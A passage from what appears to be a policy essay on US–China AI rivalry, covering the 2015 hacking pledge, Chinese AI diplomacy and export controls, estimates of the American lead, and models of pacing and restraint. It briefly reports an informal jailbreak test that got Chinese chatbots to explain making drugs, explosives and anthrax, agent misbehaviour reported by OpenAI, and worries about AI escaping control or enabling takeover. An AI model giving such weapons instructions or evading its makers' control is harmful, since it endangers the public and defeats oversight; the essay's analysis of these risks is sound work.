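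RAND is more cautious and recommends avoiding technical subjects altogether. It prefers topics such as risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", meaning capabilities or behaviours that should cause greater concern. The United States might learn from discussing incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

RAND gives examples of safety work that could also strengthen a rival. If developers have a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, they could use it to train that ability into the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach it to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These would be especially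 useful to Chinese developers short of advanced chips. RAND grants that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of this themselves, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

The biggest difference between AI safety and the nuclear case is that training an AI system to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to its owner, including an army, whereas a permissive action link, the lock on a nuclear warhead, does not make the warhead more powerful. The closest AI equivalent of that lock may be security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Good security keeps thieves from using a dangerous system and does not make the system more capable. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common security standards while keeping their own defences secret.

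The value of sharing also depends on whether China can already control the AI it builds. If it can, better methods of control would mainly help China, and a relative-gains theorist would withhold them. If a Chinese system might escape and do damage abroad, the United States would gain much more from making it safer. A government cannot learn from the history of nuclear locks which of these situations it faces.

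### The realist reply

Realists can accept that the United States was right to share the lock and still deny that this helps the case for slowing AI, because sharing it did not limit nuclear arsenals. Neither superpower gave up a warhead in the exchange, and both kept building nuclear weapons. The Chinese case is a stronger example. The week Hecker's delegation visited in October 1994, its hosts' laboratory conducted a nuclear test that, according to a recent history Hecker cites, demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads.

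The reply is correct, and it greatly limits what can be learned from the permissive action link. Pacing would require both countries to give up something they could otherwise build, and each might gain by cheating. The link required no such sacrifice, so its success is not evidence that the United States and China could keep to a common limit. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 also requires little sacrifice.

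But the case counts against the broader claim that talk of common interests between rivals is nonsense. The United States made itself safer by helping its rival, the Soviet Union, which did not need to be trustworthy for this to work. A government that rejects every form of AI cooperation because China is hostile would miss such opportunities.

Some technical cooperation can also help governments agree on limits later. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet specialists worked together on methods of nuclear verification, and Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping arms control agreements progress. Verification research on AI, which they rate as fairly low risk, could do the same, although a tool for checking a limit cannot make either government want one. Hecker hoped that the Chinese programme would grow in a similar way, from guarding nuclear material to making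 warheads safer, but it collapsed before then.

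## China's conduct on AI risk and on earlier technology pledges

Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China "intends to cheat" on AI arms control is a prediction about one government, so China's own record is better evidence than the Soviet record on germ weapons. China made its most relevant promise on September 25, 2015, when Xi Jinping and President Obama pledged that neither government would hack foreign companies to help its own. Like a limit on AI, the pledge required China to give up something valuable in a field where cheating is easy to deny.

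### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) records an agreement that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" intended to give companies a competitive advantage. The two sides also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime, hold high-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline, but they did not provide for inspectors or specify penalties.

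The pledge covered only part of Chinese spying. American officials accepted hacking for national security as something all states do and objected only to hacking for profit. According to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021), no Chinese leader had recognized that distinction before. But the two presidents never defined the boundary between the two kinds of hacking, although many new technologies have both military and civilian uses. The word "knowingly" left another gap. According to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, the hackers were a mixture of soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the Chinese government probably did not direct them all to the same degree.

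Xi made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the U.S. Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat* that by the summer of 2015 Washington seemed ready to impose sanctions on Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials, which would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's top officials, to negotiate. China later made similar promises to Australia, Canada and Britain, and two months after the summit the G20 countries adopted almost the same wording.

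### What happened to the intrusions

FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them into American networks. Its monthly count of active intrusions was about 60 in February 2013, between 60 and 70 in 2014 according to the legal website Lawfare, and below 10 from the autumn of 2015.

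When these figures came out, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Intrusions fell again just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. Most of the drop therefore came too early for the pledge to have caused it, though the pledge may have helped keep intrusions low afterwards.

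The hacking also never stopped completely. Within weeks of the summit, the security company CrowdStrike reported new attempts against its American customers (Addady, 2015, *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement*). FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected data about navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to take it. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor companies, though FireEye did not see them steal anything.

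By 2018 experts disagreed about whether the pledge still held. In March the U.S. Trade Representative reported that Chinese espionage against American companies persisted. In July, Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*, quoted James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as saying most people thought the deal was holding. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the deal. But he also said attacks had dropped dramatically since it was made, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. By then several security companies had reported new Chinese attacks on American firms over the previous year.

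No published count measures China's return to hacking as well as FireEye measured the decline. T20 India's *Combatting the Threat of Cyber-Enabled IP Theft* cites more than 300 recorded state-sponsored intrusions against private organizations since 2009, 229 of them since 2016. Those figures cover all states, and part of the increase may come from better reporting.

### Why hacking fell and why it returned

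FireEye attributes the decline in Chinese hacking to Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of the hacking, and American indictments and threats of sanctions. Xi was centralizing control of the army's hackers and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, so he had reasons to curb the hacking regardless of what Washington wanted.

Some of the decline may also reflect better concealment rather than less hacking. According to The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h*, the army's hackers received orders to concentrate on military work, while commercial espionage moved to units connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. These units reportedly hide their work much better, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected.

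Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return, and Burke adds a third. Each leads to a different expectation.

| Explanation | What it would lead us to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **China never meant to stop** | Quieter hacking that continued throughout | Security companies found intrusions within weeks, and a more skilful agency took over |
| **China stopped complying as relations worsened** | A return during the trade war of 2018 | Most reports of new attacks date from then, but a U.S. indictment for commercial hacking came in November 2017 |
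| **The two sides drew the line differently** | Continued theft of technology with military uses | Later targets included navigation software, but also a health care organization |

The first explanation fits best but is incomplete. Segal and Laskai note that Chinese hacking increased in Southeast Asia while it fell in the United States, which suggests that Beijing's restraint depended partly on its relations with Washington. China probably gave up the hacking most likely to be noticed, kept some of the rest, and had less reason to hold back once the two governments were in a trade war. Burke suggests that Xi may also have regarded the pledge as a personal commitment to Obama that lapsed when Trump took office. If so, Jervis's warning that leaders cannot bind their successors would apply to a change of leader in the country that received the promise as well as in the one that made it.

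Nothing suggests that Chinese leaders came to think commercial hacking was wrong. One analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief, a security publication, that the American distinction between companies and the state makes little sense to leaders who control the most important parts of their economy. China also gave up little by making the promise, since it never admitted any earlier theft. Beijing may have made one real concession. The Washington Post, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that China had quietly arrested a handful of hackers at American urging, but that it was not clear whether they belonged to the military.

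Such a promise can hold for a time and then fail. Suppose cheating brings a gain of *g*, the chance of being caught is *p*, and the penalty if caught is *s*. A government that cares only about these quantities complies when *ps* is greater than *g*. With a gain of 2, a penalty of 8 and a 50 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 4, so the government complies. If better hackers reduce the chance of being caught to 20 percent, the expected penalty falls to 1.6, which is less than the gain, so the government cheats.

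The penalty also deters cheating only if China can avoid it by complying. If Washington has already imposed three-quarters of the punishment as part of a wider trade dispute, China can lose only another 2 by cheating. Even with the original 50 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is then 1. Segal and Laskai likewise suggest that American tariffs and investment restrictions may have persuaded Chinese policymakers that they had little to gain from honouring the agreement.

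### Chinese statements about AI

China's international actions on AI risk have mostly been statements. These are weak evidence of what a government will do, because one that plans to cheat can make them as easily as one that does not. An act that requires a government to give something up is better evidence, since an insincere government would rather avoid the sacrifice.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is sensible and may help officials in each country resist proposals to automate a launch. But neither leader gave up a weapon or plan he was known to want, and neither government can inspect the other's command system. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They cite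 the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China has also set up related frameworks for the United Nations, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. These efforts give China a leading role in discussions of AI, which serves its interests whether or not it cares about the danger.

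Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China's absence counts somewhat against the simplest version of the exploitation objection, that China signs every harmless appeal to look responsible, though Beijing may prefer institutions that it leads. Since Washington stayed out too, the episode is weak evidence about China in particular.

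### Rules and testing at home

Domestic rules burden China more than diplomacy does, because Chinese companies have to follow them. China has regulated AI more heavily than the United States has, including through the incident reporting that RAND thought American officials might learn from. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China introduced an AI Safety and Development Institute, a network of organizations working on how to test models and reduce their risks. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, who attended the introduction, describes the network's work as advanced.

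Tests of Chinese models are less reassuring. In late 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, tried to get leading Chinese chatbots to explain how to make dangerous drugs, explosives and anthrax. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max both did so within minutes. He used a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier but OpenAI had long since blocked. DeepSeek reported in its own technical papers that users could get around its safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models, but said that an additional control system had fixed the problem.

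This was an informal test of a few products, and those models are now old. It also concerned misuse by customers rather than a system escaping its makers' control. But it shows that a country can have many AI rules without having safe models. Colville's group has repeatedly found that Chinese models reliably follow the party's limits on political speech. The government can evidently make its companies comply when it cares enough, so weak safeguards against weapons instructions probably reflect its priorities in 2025.

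Colville thinks China puts growth and national strategy ahead of safety when they conflict. Provincial governments have a long history of ignoring central rules to meet economic targets, as they did with environmental protection in the 1990s and 2000s. Open-source AI has also been part of the central government's development strategy since 2021, and restricting who may download a dangerous model would undermine that strategy. When Xi promoted the Shanghai organization in November 2025, he promised more open-source cooperation.

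China might break an AI treaty because local officials defy Beijing, which is a different problem from Beijing lying. Xi could make a sincere promise that a province then breaks to protect its own AI company.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

Of the steps China has proposed, controls on technology exports would cost it the most. On October 16, 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

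AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would also cover Chinese companies that deploy models containing restricted technology abroad. Foreign customers could still use models over the internet, and technology that developers have already made public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country.

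Adopting the draft would be costly for China because some Chinese companies would lose foreign business. But the draft restricts the transfer of technology and does not limit development within China. A government worried about relative gains would act this way, and Washington has followed the same reasoning with its chip controls. The draft is good evidence that Beijing regards AI as a source of national power, but it does not show whether Beijing would accept a limit on its own most capable systems.

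The draft is also relevant to Colville's suggestion that China could not reverse course on open source. Beijing kept its open-source strategy while tightening control elsewhere, exempting what developers have already published and offering easier licences for open-source exports.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

How much China would gain by cheating depends on what it is trying to build. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage and agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

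Critics of the AI race narrative argue that China has not developed AI with anything like the secrecy of a nuclear weapons project, and that its leaders do not talk in public as though they were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They also argue that much of the American lobbying about a race comes from technology companies that benefit from lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. Triolo adds that the Chinese companies building the most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages each government to interpret even the other's precautions as hostile moves.

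The story could still be true despite its American origin, just as the danger of nuclear war was real despite Soviet support for the peace movements. The behaviour that Rendall and colleagues cite is better evidence, though the October draft weakens part of it, because China is now tightening its technology controls. They also note that they are describing China's public conduct. The Soviet germ weapons programme was secret, so a test of public conduct would have missed it for years.

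Chinese leaders have long wanted to lead in AI. According to Colville, the State Council's 2017 national plan listed a stronger international position as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" in global technological competition and would have a "lead goose effect", a reference to the bird that sets the course for a flying formation. The government later set a target of 70 percent AI penetration in the economy and society within two years. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

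Most of this evidence concerns technological leadership and the use of AI across the economy. A government can want both without believing that the first superintelligence will decide the balance of power. The evidence of China's general ambition in AI is very strong, but American writers often use it as proof of a state-run race to superintelligence, for which the evidence is weak.

The security dilemma could also change Beijing's position. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it concludes that the United States is racing. Triolo fears that if Beijing believes an American breakthrough is imminent, it could even act against Taiwan, where American companies have their most advanced chips made.

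If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, it has less to gain from breaking an agreement to limit it, and the United States could slow down at less risk. But China would give up little by promising not to build something it had no plans to build, so its signature would be weak evidence of how it would behave if its plans changed.

### The language of shared destiny

China describes its AI diplomacy as part of building "a community of shared destiny for mankind", a phrase Xi's government applies to its whole foreign policy. The phrase resembles the shared-risk framing, but Colville suspects it serves mainly to spread Chinese influence. In this reading, the universal-sounding language supports Beijing's doctrine that states should not interfere in one another's affairs, and that doctrine protects a system that puts national goals ahead of individual freedoms.

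Chinese documents support part of this reading. The 2017 plan encouraged companies to use the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme, to take their AI abroad, and Xi announced his AI governance initiative at a Belt and Road gathering. In August 2025 Guangxi's party secretary wrote in the party's leading theoretical journal about building a "community of common destiny" with Southeast Asia through AI development. China's internet regulator published a national AI safety framework that uses much of the vocabulary of Western safety researchers. An official commentary said the framework would help "gain international trust" and lay the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally.

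China clearly wants influence, but it may also care about safety. A government can want both safer AI and credit for it, and Western states and companies also use technical standards to promote their own interests. We can learn more from what the proposals leave out, as with the Krefeld Appeal, which never mentioned Soviet missiles. None of the Chinese initiatives that Colville describes would limit what Chinese developers may build. They offer cooperation, exports and a seat in an organization, and a state could accept all of these while developing AI as fast as it can.

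China's wish for influence might still give other countries some leverage. If China wants developing countries to trust its AI, a public finding that it had broken rules it helped write would hurt it. The hacking pledge suggests this leverage is limited. China had endorsed the pledge at the G20 and in separate agreements with American allies, yet The Strategist found that by 2018 China was clearly or probably violating it in all three countries examined, including the United States and Germany.

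### What the record predicts about a limit on AI

China's conduct after 2015 supports a narrower prediction than Dodge and Hochberg's. Under a credible threat, China would probably sign a limit on AI and visibly reduce the work outsiders could most easily see. It might then move some of the forbidden work to people who hide it better, and it would have less reason to hold back if Washington punished it anyway over trade or Taiwan. This prediction deserves only moderate confidence because it rests mainly on one case whose causes remain in dispute.

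The hacking pledge prohibited hacking only when it had a commercial purpose, which a foreign observer can rarely prove. An AI agreement that banned "military" or "dangerous" development would have the same weakness. A limit on something measurable, such as the compute used to train a model, would leave less room for argument. Penalties and rewards would also have to depend on compliance with that limit, which is difficult for two governments with so many other disputes.

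In one respect, the 2015 pledge was a harder test than an AI limit might be, because China gained only relief from American pressure by giving up commercial theft. A limit on AI could also protect China, as a lock on a nuclear warhead protected the Soviet Union. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must remain under human control, and if he means it, he has his own reason to comply. His proposals so far give little sign that he would accept a burdensome limit for this reason. Xiao thinks sweeping agreements are unrealistic for now and recommends smaller steps, such as joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents, which the two governments agreed on in September 2026.

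In other respects an AI limit would be harder to enforce. American companies had their own reasons to look for Chinese hackers in their networks, but a secret training project might have no victim to report it, so enforcement would depend heavily on [whether other states could detect it in time](#whether-cheating-on-an-ai-agreement-could-be-detected-in-time). The gain from cheating could also be far larger. If it were worth 10 to China and the worst available penalty were 8, China would come out ahead even if it were sure to be punished afterwards, so other states would have to stop the project before it succeeded.

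That gain of 10 assumes that the system would obey Beijing. Stolen trade secrets posed no danger to the thief, so China's history of hacking cannot show how its leaders would act if they thought a secret AI project might escape their control.

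## What a slowdown would cost the United States in its lead over China

The strength of the unilateral restraint objection depends partly on how much of its lead the United States would lose. That depends on how far ahead it is, how much and for how long it slows down, and how fast China advances in the meantime. Amodei's September plan capped an American slowdown at the length of the lead, so any error in measuring the lead would cause an equal error in the cap.

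### How far ahead American models are

Most published estimates compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. They are a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because a Chinese company makes the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and American companies make the leading closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched Kimi's score on an index that puts models of different dates on a common scale. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days on December 3. It grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

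Tests of hacking skill show a larger gap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimated lead depends heavily on the test used. The research group Epoch AI keeps a general index of capability, on which open models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. A reader replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, looked up Kimi K3.1 Pro there and found that an American model had first beaten its score on April 23, six months before Kimi's launch. The same model was therefore about two months behind at release on one index and six months behind on another. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but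 eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, so the larger figure may be more accurate.

People who follow the competition professionally give a similar range. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimated the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, says six to nine months.

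The model comparisons leave out unreleased systems. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. When OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns, the model did not count toward the measured American lead. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the published one. Six months is a reasonable middle estimate, though I would not be surprised by three or nine.

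### Forethought's argument about compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the main American advantage over China is compute, not a few months' lead in research. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and Parrack thinks that lead is worth years. Parrack has in mind a slowdown in research only, for instance through a cap on the compute used for it, while companies continue to deploy AI. Parrack assumes that such a slowdown is wise on safety grounds and considers only whether the American lead is large enough to allow it.

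Parrack credits Lennart Heim with an earlier version of the argument, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). That paper estimated that the United States had 77 percent of total compute capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six to one. Wang puts the ratio at seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. The exact ratio is uncertain, but all four estimates put the United States far ahead.

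In Parrack's calculation, a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, because the American total is spread over several companies. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers, but research does not speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models.

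That is close to the square root of 3.5, so on this estimate a laboratory needs roughly four times the compute to work twice as fast. If the same rule holds throughout, the American laboratory could match its rival's research speed with 29 percent of its own research compute and use the rest for safety and security. If it used 57 percent, which is twice the rival's research compute, it would work about 1.4 times as fast as the rival, and its lead would grow.

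Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models became as capable as American ones, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. The ratio could be higher if both countries used the same amount of compute for research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and each uses half a unit for research. That leaves China 0.5 units for deployment and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. This assumes that only one American laboratory does the research. If three each used half a unit, the ratio would still be 15.

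Parrack adds two reasons why pacing might shrink the American lead less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might avoid some delays. A slower pace would also give laboratories time to protect themselves against spies. Without that protection, China could erase much of the lead overnight by stealing their work. Avoiding delays can offset only part of a serious slowdown, since a year at half speed loses six months of progress. The security argument seems stronger to me, because a lead that a rival can steal isn't worth much.

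### Where the compute argument is weak

The United States' large advantage in compute has not given it a large lead in models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three, despite American efforts to deny China chips. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the newsletter Interconnects judged it a true frontier model that its maker had built with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

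RAND explains that training a frontier model takes only a fraction of even an American company's compute. China has enough for that, but the shortage limits how widely it can deploy AI and how many approaches it can try. The compute argument therefore supports the claim about AI workers better than the claim about research speed.

The ratio of nine to one could also fall. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute while the United States could not. If a single Chinese project had all of China's 1 unit and faced an American laboratory with a fifth of the American total, or 1.8 units, the American laboratory would be only about 1.3 times as fast by the square-root rule. If smuggling doubled the compute of every Chinese laboratory, the American advantage in speed would also drop from 1.9 to about 1.3.

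Anthropic describes a future in which China catches up through loopholes in the export controls and through distillation. China would have more trouble making the chips itself. The AI Futures Project points out that advanced chips require lithography machines that one Dutch company makes, and it expects China's leading chipmaker to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. The American advantage in compute should therefore last through a slowdown of a year or two if Washington enforces the export controls.

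Automated research makes the effect of a slowdown harder to estimate, because a lead of a given number of months matters more when progress is faster. If AI ability doubles every three months, a six-month lead means the leader's systems are 4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. Losing six months just as AI takes over AI research could therefore set the United States back far more than losing them earlier.

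How far this could go depends partly on whether AI can keep improving its own software without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the objection that many new algorithms help only in very large training runs and so depend on compute, but concludes that the effect is probably small. If so, timing could matter more than Parrack's ratio implies, and the realist's worry about losing a few months becomes more serious. But fast automated research is also the reason Amodei thought AI developers might lose control, so racing is most dangerous in the same months that a lead is most valuable.

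Parrack's argument depends on AI workers obeying. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. If agents are unreliable, a country with nine times as many of them also has nine times as many that could misbehave.

### When a six-month lead would disappear

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters for pacing is what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, likewise expect an American slowdown to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill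 and worse algorithms to steal.

In a hypothetical example, the United States starts six months ahead of China, with progress measured in months of full-speed American research. It then works at half speed for a year, so it advances six months instead of twelve. China has kept the gap from widening in recent years, so the example assumes that it normally advances at the full American pace.

If none of China's progress depends on the United States, China advances 12 months during the year and catches up by the end of it. If half of China's progress comes from American work and slows along with it, China moves at three-quarters of its usual pace and advances 9 months, which leaves the United States 3 months ahead.

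| Months into the slowdown | American lead if China keeps its pace | Lag that Raschka's method would report in that case | American lead if half of China's progress depends on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **3** | 4.5 | 6 | 5.25 |
| **6** | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| **9** | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| **12** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the column for Raschka's method, the reported lag would stay at six months for the first six months of the slowdown, because China would still be reaching levels that American models had reached six months earlier, before the slowdown began. By the end of that period, half the real lead would be gone. A government that watched only the published lag would learn of the loss late and then see the lag fall by a month every month.

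More generally, if the lead is *L* months, the United States works at a fraction *s* of full speed, and a share *h* of China's progress is homegrown, the lead lasts *L* / (*h*(1 − *s*)) months. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts 12 months if all of China's progress is homegrown and 24 if half is. A three-month lead, close to Raschka's figure, would last 6 or 12 months, and a nine-month lead would last 18 or 36.

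Parrack's estimate gives some reason to set *h* near one-half. If an American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, Chinese research alone should move at about half the American pace. China has been keeping up, so the other half most likely comes from copying. Chinese researchers may also get more out of each chip than Parrack assumes, in which case *h* is higher and the lead disappears sooner. Nobody has measured *h* well.

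The example may overstate how long the American lead would last, because China could keep learning for a while from models that American companies released before the slowdown. If China's pace fell only after six months, the lead would shrink to 1.5 months by the end of the year and disappear after 18 months instead of 24. But American companies can try to stop distillation. If they cut off all copying, and Chinese research moved at half speed on its own, the lead would stay at six months for as long as both countries kept to those speeds.

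Half speed is realistic for the proposals now under discussion. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable at 15 percent. Their sample company spends 64 percent, so the cap would cut its research compute to less than a quarter, which means about half speed under Parrack's square-root rule. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of runaway progress by about a year. The American lead in the example is six months, so a one-year delay would put China six months ahead if it kept its pace and the cap bound only American companies.

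That calculation is the best quantitative support for the realist objection. A month at half speed would shorten the US lead by at most two weeks, but a delay of a year or more would erase it unless China slowed down too. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want to use it to set up something more durable. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reaches a compatible conclusion, that the country can slow down but must seriously pursue Chinese restraint in return.

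However, China would find it easier to catch up with the United States than to pull ahead, because a follower can copy the leader's work. At the frontier, China would have to do its own research, with less compute than the United States.

### Restraint as a way to reassure a rival

The calculation so far treats every month of lead as a benefit and leaves out a danger that Patell and Guest (2026) describe in *Demonstrating Restraint*. If China or Russia believes that the United States is about to gain lasting dominance through AI, it may attack first or [sabotage the American project](#what-realist-arguments-assume-about-controlling-advanced-ai). A war would be extremely damaging for the United States even if it won, so the United States might gain from limiting itself.

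They would limit how the United States uses AI, not how fast it builds it. The country would show its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if its AI made that easy. They treat slower development and a deliberate balance of capability as separate ways to lower the same risk. They also doubt that AI will bring lasting dominance, but a rival can act on its fear of American dominance even if that fear is mistaken.

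Their reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States will gain such dominance, and *u* its estimate of the chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival would lose *H* by losing its independence and *W* by attacking now, it has reason to attack when *puH* is greater than *W*. Suppose *H* is 100 and *W* is 20. If the rival puts both chances at one-half, its expected loss from waiting is 25, so it attacks. If American promises bring *u* down to 0.3, the expected loss falls to 15 and it does not attack.

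In this example, the rival needs only enough reassurance to fall below the threshold, not complete trust in the United States, so Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible than it first appears. A slowdown could have the same effect through the other term, because lowering *p* to 0.3 also reduces the cost of waiting to 15.

The promise is hard to make believable. A state can try to show good faith by giving something up at the start, such as an expensive project. Patell and Guest explain that this fails here because a state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals gains even more from avoiding an early attack than an honest state does, so it would make the same sacrifice and wait. Public promises work a little better because leaders look bad when they break them, but a dominant state might stop caring about its reputation abroad, and voters at home might not mind.

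They see more promise in having the United States hand over assets that it would get back only if it kept its word, though the sums might have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from dominance. The most ambitious idea is to build AI that cannot or will not help subjugate another country. If this worked and rivals could verify it, they would no longer have to fear American intentions. But nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also have to rule out a second, secret system and be sure that the first would not help build a successor without the same limits.

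The general approach has some precedent. During the Cold War, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war.

### The realist reply

A realist would say that nothing outweighs these difficulties. In Mearsheimer's theory, no state can be certain of another's long-term intentions, and Patell and Guest concede that advanced AI makes this uncertainty worse. A promise from today's United States is weak evidence of what a far more powerful United States would do, and its leaders may change or come to want different things once dominance is within reach. Chinese leaders who reason this way will rely on their own strength whatever Washington promises.

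If nothing Washington says can reassure Beijing, that is a good argument against relying on promises, but not an argument for racing. In that case, an American race for dominance gives Beijing the strongest reason to attack. A slower pace is more believable than a promise because it changes what the United States can do rather than what it says it intends.

The realist has two better answers. One is that nuclear weapons already deter a preventive attack. Attacking the United States could bring nuclear retaliation, which makes *W* very large and leaves little danger for restraint to reduce. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is, and the numbers in the inequality above are only illustrations. If the risk is tiny, reassurance is worth too little to justify giving up six months of lead.

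A shrinking lead can also frighten the leader. A year at half speed could make the United States the declining power in Fearon's commitment problem, considering whether to act before China catches up. Although slowing down would calm Beijing at first, it might later alarm Washington. Reciprocal limits would avoid this by slowing both countries, but the terms would be contentious. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal.

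Both sides of this argument assume that the United States would control its AI. A rival might instead fear an American system that nobody controls. Promises about American intentions would not reduce that fear, and neither would a larger American lead, but slower and more careful development might.

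## Whether cheating on an AI agreement could be detected in time

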